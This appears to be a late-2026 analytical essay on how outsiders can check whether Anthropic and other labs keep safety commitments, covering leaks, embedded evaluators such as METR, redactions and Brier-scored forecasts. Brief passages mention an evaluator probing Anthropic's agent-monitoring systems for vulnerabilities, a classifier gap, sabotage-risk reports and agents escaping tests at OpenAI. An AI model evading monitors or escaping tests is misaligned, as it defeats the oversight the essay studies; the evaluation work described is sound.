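Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but few for two companies with thousands of employees. Readers can't tell how many worked at each lab, or how many had seen the tests themselves. Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, so there had probably been a serious debate about it, as the story reported.

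The story also changes how much that pause counts as evidence, because if Anthropic could not make its strongest models safe enough to sell, it had less choice than its announcement suggested. Some people at both labs wanted to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Leaks from a competitor need even more care. In a memo that leaked in the spring, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, described Anthropic as elitist and alleged that it had overstated its annual revenue rate by billions of dollars, according to Axios. The memo is very poor evidence about Anthropic's accounts, though it is good evidence of how OpenAI's sales leadership wanted its staff to see Anthropic.

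### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

In a large company, somebody will nearly always resign in protest. Suppose each of a lab's N employees independently has a small chance p of doing so publicly in a given year. Then:

P(at least one public resignation) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Two imaginary labs have 3,000 employees each, and p is 1 in 1,000 at the careful lab and 1 in 300 at the reckless one. The probability of at least one public resignation is 95 percent at the careful lab and almost 100 percent at the reckless one, so a single resignation barely helps to tell them apart. Ten or more in a year would help much more, because the probability of that is about 0.1 percent at the careful lab and 54 percent at the reckless one. Real resignations are not independent, as Benton's decision to speak after Coxon shows, so ten within a month would be weaker evidence of recklessness than these probabilities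 imply.

Silence is hard to interpret too, because an employee can stay quiet for the money, out of loyalty, or because there is nothing alarming to report. People who think a lab is reckless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave, so those who remain will tend to approve of it. Many also own shares. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after *Vox* exposed it that May. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce them.

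### Why OpenAI's record looks worse

The public can now read OpenAI's founders arguing about money in 2017 and a co-founder's testimony about the week the board fired Sam Altman. Almost nothing comparable is available from Anthropic, whose founders have stayed together and have not sued one another. Google DeepMind's leaders are even harder to study because they work inside a much larger company. Someone who compares OpenAI's private emails with Anthropic's public essays will almost certainly conclude that Anthropic's leaders are better people. They may be, but the comparison would favor them even if the two groups were identical.

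Only one case, about copyright, has exposed any of Anthropic's private reasoning. Authors sued the company for using their books to train Claude, and in June 2025 a federal judge found that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". That September the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, so there was no trial. People who cut corners on copyright may still be scrupulous about catastrophic risk. But the case gives a rare look at the private conduct of Anthropic's leaders, who took a shortcut when following a rule would have slowed them down.

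A fair comparison would need similar documents from both companies. For Anthropic, the most useful would be the messages its leaders sent one another before they decided in February 2026 to withdraw the promise to pause. Their public explanation would be more credible if the messages were mostly about the reasons they later gave, while a focus on the release schedule or the coming sale of shares would strengthen their critics' case.

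## How much can outside evaluators see and say?

Private messages may not come out for years. Until then, outsiders have to judge a lab by what they can observe, and a test whose result only the lab can see cannot settle a public dispute. If Anthropic quietly decided not to train a dangerous model, the staff who knew might come to believe the restraint claim, but everyone else would have only the company's word.

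If a company could prove without any downside that it behaved well, but doesn't, we should suspect that it behaved badly. But frontier labs nearly always have another good reason to keep quiet, so their secrecy is only weak evidence of misconduct, though it also leaves good conduct unproven.

### What reaches the public

Some information comes out because a lab chooses to publish it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses of its models. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it made Anthropic's past protection against known chemical and biological weapons look worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because this one revealed alarming things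 that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His praise depends on the company "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check.

Laws and market rules compel other disclosures, such as the safety frameworks that California requires and the prospectus in which Anthropic said it had reached the research-automation threshold. But companies write these documents themselves and can leave out much of the evidence behind them.

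Outsiders can also test a public model for themselves, compare two versions of a safety policy, and record when a safety report appeared. They cannot test an unreleased model or see whether Anthropic's researchers keep to the 14-day waiting period.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to see more than other outsiders can. When Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in September 2026, he said they would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called embedded evaluation the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

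Brinsa reports that one of the most useful facts METR obtained at Anthropic was the date each model became available to most employees. An evaluator who knew that date and the date training ended could check whether the company had observed a waiting period before releasing the model internally. The check could miss earlier use by a small team, but it would be much better evidence than a press release.

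Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

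Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Secrecy makes tests hard to repeat, because other people need to know what the test was and be able to use the model.

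Evaluators with access have already published unwelcome findings. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updates* also record that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring too, and OpenAI then expanded it. These findings show that METR will criticise companies that give it access. But none of them required a company to cancel a profitable release, so they don't show how a company would react to a very expensive criticism.

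### Who pays, and who can end it

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but did accept free tokens for using Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR has its own funding, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But several AI companies have given it access and tokens, and it would have little to evaluate if it annoyed them all and lost that access.

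Accenture is less independent. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator can't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would survive without Anthropic, but it is an awkward choice to inspect a supplier whose product it relies on so heavily.

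Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The host company must therefore settle both with each evaluator, and an evaluator that asks for too much may lose the job to one that asks for less.

Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

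He is right about authority. A bank cannot turn its examiners away or replace them with friendlier ones, and the examiners can order it to change. American national banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, so inspectors can stay independent of the companies that fund them. Company funding threatens that independence more when the company also chooses the inspector. If Anthropic turned METR away, it would probably suffer no more than some embarrassment.

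The comparison also fails in a way that makes redactions more important. Bank examiners keep most of what they find at a particular bank confidential, which is tolerable because they can act on it themselves. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on persuading other people. Withholding its evidence therefore weakens METR much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner. (Legal powers are not enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix problems they had found.)

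Gyges goes further and says that proposing METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This is less convincing, because in the same essay Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and he has since proposed a law that would let the government block training. Gyges's suspicion would seem much more plausible if Anthropic lobbied against such powers and argued that METR's presence made them unnecessary.

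### What METR could say in November

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what such access gives the public. Anthropic showed METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. The access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

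The effort was also small. Two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks to understand a company with thousands of employees, which amounts to about half a year of one person's work.

METR alone decided its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR did both. It reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

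Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. It had withheld much less in March, when METR (2026) reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The version METR received included five passages that were missing from the public one.

The rule for the November assessment covered "any non-public information", which is almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. The terms Anthropic announced in October, three weeks before METR published the assessment, are narrower and limit redactions to preset categories. The rules may differ because the assessment began in August, before the new terms were announced. Under the October terms, Anthropic might have had to let METR publish more, since forecasts and estimates of research speed do not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. METR's next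 assessment will show whether the new terms make a difference. If Anthropic again withholds most of the important evidence, either the categories are not narrow or the company is not keeping to them.

### Was it a fair bargain?

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. This is reasonable, because no law forced Anthropic to show METR its training data, and a company that expected the data to be published would probably have refused. Without the report, the public would have had to rely on benchmark scores for released models and on Anthropic's own statement that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2".

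Critics should also take the stated reason for the redactions seriously, since people who make the acceleration objection can hardly want Anthropic to publish instructions for faster AI research. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead, so both a sincere lab and a purely commercial one would have asked for them.

Brinsa objects that the bargain gave the public the verdict without the evidence. METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Withholding the evidence matters more because much of it, METR says, had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous. People who doubt that AI caused most of the speedup might read the same data differently, but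 they cannot see it.

In a rough calculation with invented numbers, redactions do the most harm among readers who distrust METR, the people it most needs to persuade. Suppose a reader who is undecided about whether Anthropic's pace has doubled thinks METR would report a doubling with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so METR's report raises the reader's belief from 50% to 80%. If METR had published all its evidence, other experts might have exposed half of any false reports. The probability of an unexposed false report would then be 0.1, and a report that withstood scrutiny would raise belief to 89%. Suppose another undecided reader thinks METR is too close to Anthropic and puts the chance of a false report at 0.4. That reader's belief rises to 67% without the evidence and 80% with it. The redactions therefore leave the trusting reader's belief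 9 percentage points lower than full publication would, and the suspicious reader's 13 points lower.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a company can keep commercial secrets out of print and still share them privately with a committee that has to judge the risks. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena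 Anthropic.

Byrne's second request is the better test of Anthropic's motives. Publishing the evidence would certainly give it to rivals, while a confidential copy would reach them only if it leaked. That risk is real, and METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few committee members read the report in a secure room. If it refused even that, its stated reason would explain the refusal much less well than it explains a refusal to publish.

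Anthropic's view of what is too sensitive to publish can also change quickly. On the day White refused the first request, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve, which at least one critic suspected was among the redacted evidence. If the critic was right, the company disclosed that secret within a month, once OpenAI had disclosed the same one.

### Employees as a source

Six evaluators cannot watch thousands of employees, so they depend on staff to tell them where to look. Anthropic says it encourages employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. A worried researcher can therefore take a concern to an outsider without leaking to the press, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about it. This is an improvement on an internal complaint, which the public hears about only if the company or the person who complained reveals it.

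The channel works only if staff believe it is safe to use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to protect whistleblowers, but a company rarely admits to punishing someone for raising a safety concern. It is more likely to say that the person mishandled confidential information, as OpenAI said of the three researchers it dismissed in October. A clear written rule about what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would make such disputes easier to judge, because the company could not later call a permitted conversation a breach.

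### What outsiders can see of each test

Courts can sometimes force a lab to disclose information it won't share, but usually years later. The last column of the table lists what outsiders will probably never learn unless the lab cooperates or a court orders disclosure.

| Test | Visible at once | Visible later | Hidden without cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct at a capability threshold | The lab's announcement and the policy then in force | A faster trend across several public models | The performance of unreleased models, and whether staff keep to a waiting period |
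| A rival moves ahead | Release dates, benchmark scores and late or missing safety reports | Employees' accounts of requests for more time | Planned and actual dates of safety tests |
| A law would bind the lab | Endorsements and public letters | Lobbying totals, election spending and leaked drafts | Amendments the lab requests in private |
| Shareholders want growth | The share price and announced delays | Quarterly revenue, spending commitments and changes to the board | Finished models the lab holds back, and the trustees' advice |
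| Influence on rivals | A rival's announcement of a similar practice | Whether the practice keeps its substance | The rival's reasons and internal schedule |

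## How well have supporters and critics predicted events?

Outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab, so they often rely on people who claim to know how it will behave. One way to decide whom to trust is to compare these people's predictions with what happened. A prediction counts only if its author published it before the outcome, others can check it, and it bears on safety-motivated labs or the technology they fear.

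### How to score a forecast

Forecasters who state a probability can get a *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On October 19, 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 75% chance that Anthropic would announce a stock market listing by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). Anthropic listed a month later, so the traders score (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06. If it had stayed private, they would have scored 0.56.

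Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Most writers who make predictions about safety-motivated labs don't give a probability. A writer who says that rivals "might" follow could mean 20% or 80%, so readers can only judge the prediction right, wrong or partly right.

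### What supporters expected

On October 14, 2023, Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published the fullest case for such policies, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He described a future in which labs would promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities and governments would turn those promises into "hard regulation". A lab whose models might be able to seize control would then have to stop scaling until it understood them well enough to show that they were safe. Hubinger called this one story of success and did not necessarily expect it to happen by default. He came closer to a forecast when he wrote that Anthropic's rivals "might be willing to put out their own RSPs" under enough pressure.

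Hubinger also gave a shrewd reason to ask companies for promises early, which is that they give up future value more easily than present value. The same reasoning implies that a company will want to withdraw its promise once the future value becomes present value, but he did not draw that conclusion.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on the idea of scaling policies, was more guarded that autumn. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if the company's safeguards were late, but that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

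In an investor pitch that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2023, however, it had written publicly that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities.

In his best-known dated forecast, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The same month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" (systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines) in late 2026 or early 2027.

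### What critics expected

Siméon Campos, who was working on technical standards for AI, published *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* on October 25, 2023. He predicted that, "given their track record," labs would not implement ambitious policies without government intervention. He also expected them to lobby for a weak version of the rules by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation or their country's position in the international race.

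Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company go ahead with a dangerous system if it fears that worse companies will do so first. He thought this destroyed the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic's first policy had only a weakened version of the clause. According to GovAI, Anthropic mainly justified its 2026 rewrite by arguing that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Campos had identified this reasoning more than two years earlier.

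A supporter replied that Campos had given only one short paragraph to the real disagreement, whether a weak first law would make a stronger one easier to pass. The supporter expected that "new policy windows will keep arising in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy, but Campos thought there would be too little time to improve a bad law.

Others doubted particular safeguards. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees. In early 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's essay wrote that voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to make companies pause unilaterally until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer still considered such policies useful, so people who doubted the promises did not always oppose the labs.

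In April 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, belongs to neither side. It follows a fictional leading lab that uses its AI to speed up its research. In early 2026, the lab makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would without AI. It later progresses twice as fast, and by January 2027 three times as fast.

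| Date | Author | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic, to investors | The makers of the best 2025–26 models will be too far ahead to catch | The lead has changed hands several times | Miss so far |
| October 2023 | Hubinger | Other labs might publish scaling policies | OpenAI did so in two months, Google DeepMind in seven | Hit |
| October 2023 | Hubinger | Governments turn the policies into hard regulation | Some laws require policies but leave companies to write them | Partly right |
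| October 2023 | Supporter replying to Campos | New chances to regulate will keep coming | Several state laws and federal bills | Hit |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Probably true at some AI companies, and late | Miss |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Deadline has not passed | Too early |
| October 2023 | Campos | No ambitious scaling policies without government | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Hit |
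| October 2023 | Campos | Labs will push for weak rules | Often true, but Amodei now proposes a power to stop training | Partly right |
| May 2024 | Stein-Perlman | Shareholders may be able to overrule the Trust | The founders and employees can do so together, but the public cannot | Partly right |
| Early 2025 | Reviewer of Hubinger's essay | Voluntary policies will not make companies pause until they are reasonably safe | Short, partial pauses | Hit so far |
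| April 2026 | Mowshowitz | Anthropic will not pause for long at an important cost | A six-week pretraining delay | Disputed |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI doubles algorithmic progress in 2026 and triples it by January 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to this | Hit so far |

Supporters and critics each made two predictions that came true. None of the critics' predictions has clearly failed, partly because most critics predicted that something would not happen and set no date. A different selection of predictions could easily change these counts.

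### Did any lab pause?

People disagree about Anthropic's six-week delay because nobody had agreed what would count as a pause. In February 2026 Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would "actually unilaterally pause or slow AI development (by a significant amount)" because of a scaling policy. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the line. OpenAI's written framework called for a halt in August, but the company paused only some of its work, for two weeks. Anthropic delayed pretraining for longer, but no policy required it to. Karnofsky was therefore right, unless a two-week partial pause counts as significant.

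The delay comes closer to meeting Mowshowitz's condition about cost than the one about length. Anthropic could lose billions of dollars in sales, but six weeks is hard to call an extended period when its researchers carry on with other work. If the original pledge had specified a number of weeks, it would have prevented the dispute.

Prediction markets do publish numbers, so they can get Brier scores. Three markets asked about pauses:

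- Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* asked whether one of the three companies would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The length of the pause did not matter, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question. In December 2024 the 81 forecasters on Metaculus gave it 4%.
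- Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13% in June 2026. Its rules required only that one of four companies pause "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons before 2027.
- 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price on October 10, with a deadline at the end of that month.

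| Question | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in all large training runs before 2026 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| Pause in any research, training or development before 2027 | 13% | Yes, on a plain reading | 0.757 |
| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | No public sign of one | 0.160 |
| Anthropic announces a listing by the end of 2026 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |

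The average is 0.245, almost what someone would score by answering 50% every time. But the second question accounts for about three quarters of the total. If the people who run that market decided that OpenAI's August pause did not count, the average would fall to 0.06, which is very good. Four questions are too few to judge the traders, especially when the result depends so much on one disputed definition.

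The October question also shows how much a deadline matters. Traders thought a pause quite likely, and Anthropic announced its delay a month after the question's deadline. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says only that the company "recently decided" on the delay. Pretraining was due to start in November, so Anthropic had no October run of that model to stop.

### Did governments follow?

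California's SB 53, which holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, resembles what Hubinger described. But a company can weaken its framework and then obey the weaker one, so the law is much less strict than what he had in mind. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed to a better example, Europe's code of practice for AI. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, though each company makes the first judgment about its own risks. Most of the leading developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

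Hubinger judged his own argument more harshly than these examples might justify. Discussing the 2026 rewrite, he wrote that his case for scaling policies had depended on their becoming regulation, that this was now "extremely unlikely", and that people should therefore think less of the argument. The reviewer had warned a year earlier that American companies might not face *durable* regulation of this kind soon. That warning is hard to score because SB 53 is in force but Congress could override it.

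When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it graded its own expectations from 2023. It counted rivals' adoption of similar frameworks as a success, and the failure to build consensus about risk and slow government action as disappointments. Mowshowitz added two failures that the company had left out: it was slow to prepare for the next safety level, and it had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic deserves credit for listing failures at all, but it described its 2023 hopes when it already knew which had come true, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than Hubinger's essay.

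### Does AI write the code?

Amodei's forecast was due by September 2025. That October he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But in March he had said "the code", without limiting the claim to AI companies, and most of the world's programmers were still writing much of their own. In June 2026 he claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". The second half of the forecast, that AI would write essentially all code within a year, was not true even at Anthropic by then, since its August risk report put AI's share of the code merged into its products at a "large majority".

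Amodei's forecast was right about the direction, but its date was probably wrong by a year or more. Someone who relied on it to choose a career would still have been better off than someone who dismissed it. People who think he exaggerates to attract investors can cite the missed date, and people who think he sees further than most can cite what has happened since.

Amodei's predictions about powerful AI have become harder to score. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. Anthropic's statement to the White House was much easier to score because it gave a period of a few months. In a January 2026 essay, discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor autonomously. The podcaster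 Dwarkesh Patel summarised his view as "just a few years away" in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel's wording may not mean that Amodei had changed his mind, but a forecast that reaches most people in that form has no date by which it would clearly have failed.

### How close was *AI 2027*?

Mowshowitz describes METR's finding, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as "several months ahead" of the scenario. The comparison needs a conversion, because *AI 2027* gives the speed of algorithmic progress alone, while METR estimated the overall pace, which also depends on computation. Suppose algorithms and computation normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's own example, and computation keeps growing at its usual rate. Then:

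pace of algorithmic progress = 2 × overall pace − 1

An overall pace of 1.9 means that algorithmic progress is 2.8 times as fast as before. METR attributes only about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which alone would give an overall pace of about 1.7 and make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress in late 2026 and triples it by January 2027, so Anthropic was on schedule or slightly ahead in October. This comparison is very uncertain, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace means algorithmic progress could be 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

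*AI 2027* still has the most impressive forecast in the table, because it named a quantity and a date when most people expected much less. Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, expected a speedup of at most 1.3 times for 2026. But *AI 2027* presented 2027 only as a plausible year for the most dramatic events, and by late 2025 one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his central estimate for human-level AI to around 2030. Cotra notes that METR's finding points to faster progress than *AI 2027* had projected. The scenario deserves credit, though somewhat less because of the revision.

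*AI 2027* has two endings. The leading company slows down in one and races ahead in the other, so neither choice would prove the scenario wrong as a forecast of what labs will do.

### Selective memory and vague wording

Both sides remember predictions that nobody can now check. When a reader doubted that Yudkowsky had said in advance that Anthropic's policy was empty, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions loudly in front of more than 30 people at a 2024 event. That is real evidence for the people who were there, but other readers don't know exactly what he claimed, how confident he was, or what else he predicted that day.

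Supporters' claim that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities has the same problem. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". The table omits both this assurance and Yudkowsky's prediction because nobody has produced a public text from before the outcome that contains either claim.

Some written predictions are overlooked. In 2026 a commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked for evidence that anyone had warned Anthropic that its criteria were too ambiguous, and knew of none. But Campos had complained in 2023 of "underspecified definitions of risk thresholds", which made it hard to check whether a lab had met its requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The complaints differ somewhat, because Campos wanted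 thresholds stated as probabilities of harm, while Anthropic could not tell whether its models had reached a given capability. Still, Campos had clearly warned that outsiders would struggle to hold a lab to its own thresholds.

The vaguest word in the dispute is "commitment". In 2023 a critic said Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. He now says he meant only that the text set clear conditions, and that it always allowed Anthropic to change them. Habryka replies that the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea. Hubinger's reading fits the literal text, but few readers in 2023 would have taken "commits to pausing" to mean "currently intends to pause".

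Mowshowitz says that people who expected such promises to fail should gain "Bayes points". The number of points depends on the probabilities people gave beforehand, which almost nobody wrote down. If a critic had put the chance of withdrawal at 90% and a supporter had put it at 50%, the withdrawal would favour the critic by 1.8 to 1. If the supporter had said 10%, it would favour the critic by 9 to 1.

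### Predicting conduct and predicting its effects

Critics were right to doubt that labs would keep their promises. In 2023, for example, Habryka doubted that Anthropic's conditions would make it stop scaling. Some defenders of the policy also expected Anthropic to continue, but because they thought it would have its safeguards ready in time. The critics were closer about the reason, since Anthropic dropped the promise partly because it could not see how to build the later safeguards alone.

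Someone with no special insight into AI could have roughly matched this success by assuming that companies tend to loosen voluntary promises when they become expensive to keep. The same assumption would have made that person less likely to expect OpenAI to stop some of its work in August 2026, or Anthropic to delay a training run that November without being obliged to.

Supporters predicted the spread of practices better than critics did. When only Anthropic had a policy, Hubinger expected other labs to publish their own. Both groups could be right, because this prediction concerns the influence claim and the critics' best predictions concern the restraint claim.

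The table contains no predictions of whether Anthropic will leave the world safer or more dangerous than it would have been without the company. Such a prediction would require a forecast about a world nobody can observe. Even forecasts of catastrophe in the actual world are hard to score. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction. Some answered more than 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. Anthropic turned on that level's safeguards in May 2025, and humanity has survived. After one year of survival, a 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025 and a 0.1% forecast has a score of 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, though one estimate is 50 times the other. If the yearly risk stayed constant, even ten years of survival would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.7 to 1.

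People can also agree that a prediction failed and draw opposite lessons. Karnofsky says that political will to slow AI down has been well short of what he hoped, and thinks this counts even more against campaigns for an immediate pause than against scaling policies. Habryka, who favoured asking governments directly for a slowdown, says support is near or slightly above what he expected in 2023. He instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. Two years ago, he thought the level at which he would have halted progress was more than three years away, but he now expects AI to reach roughly that level in early 2027.

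## Which tests come next, and when?

Several more events that bear on the dispute are due in the next thirteen months, and people can agree more easily on what a result would mean before they know it. In the table, supporters are people who believe the restraint claim or the influence claim, and critics are people who doubt them. For many of these events, the most likely result would be almost no evidence for either side.

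| Date | Event | Would favour supporters | Would favour critics | Would show almost nothing | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators | Labs could not pick or dismiss their own evaluators | Labs would keep those powers | General praise of outside access | Everyone |
| December 15 to February 2, then after annual results | Share lock-ups end | Employees who have sold their shares vouch for the company's restraint | Employees who have sold describe broken promises | The share price falls | Everyone, if employees speak |
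| December 31, 2026 | Safety teams, auditors and roadmaps under the White House Accord | Auditors may publish what they find, and roadmaps contain checkable goals | Companies can silence their auditors | Companies announce appointments | Everyone sees the names, few see the contracts |
| January 15, 2027 | Anthropic's framework on the pace of development | Specific limits that would slow Anthropic | No proposal, or limits that spare Anthropic | A restatement of Amodei's essay | Everyone |
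| January 2027 | Anthropic starts pretraining or delays it again | A further delay, or evaluators confirm that the security work is complete | Training starts with that work unfinished | Training starts with general assurances | Staff and evaluators |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls under the Accord | A company finds that it falls short and stops something | Standards so loose that every current practice passes | Companies say they have standards | Mostly directors and auditors |
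| From January 2027 | Federal bills | Anthropic backs a text that could stop its own training | It seeks changes that make the power unusable | It backs a bill that cannot pass | Everyone sees endorsements, few see private requests |
| By March 31, 2027 | Anthropic's first annual results | It tells investors it will delay again even if growth slows | It promises faster releases to restore growth | Growth stays strong | Everyone |
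| By mid-May 2027, normally | First conference in California's suit against OpenAI | Records later show that staff stopped tests when agents escaped | Records show that managers knew and carried on | A settlement keeps the records private | The parties, then the public if someone files the records |
| By December 31, 2027 | Anthropic's first shareholder meeting | Public shareholders back the founders after a costly delay | The founders give up a delay after losing the public vote | The founders win | Everyone |

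### The Accord's deadlines

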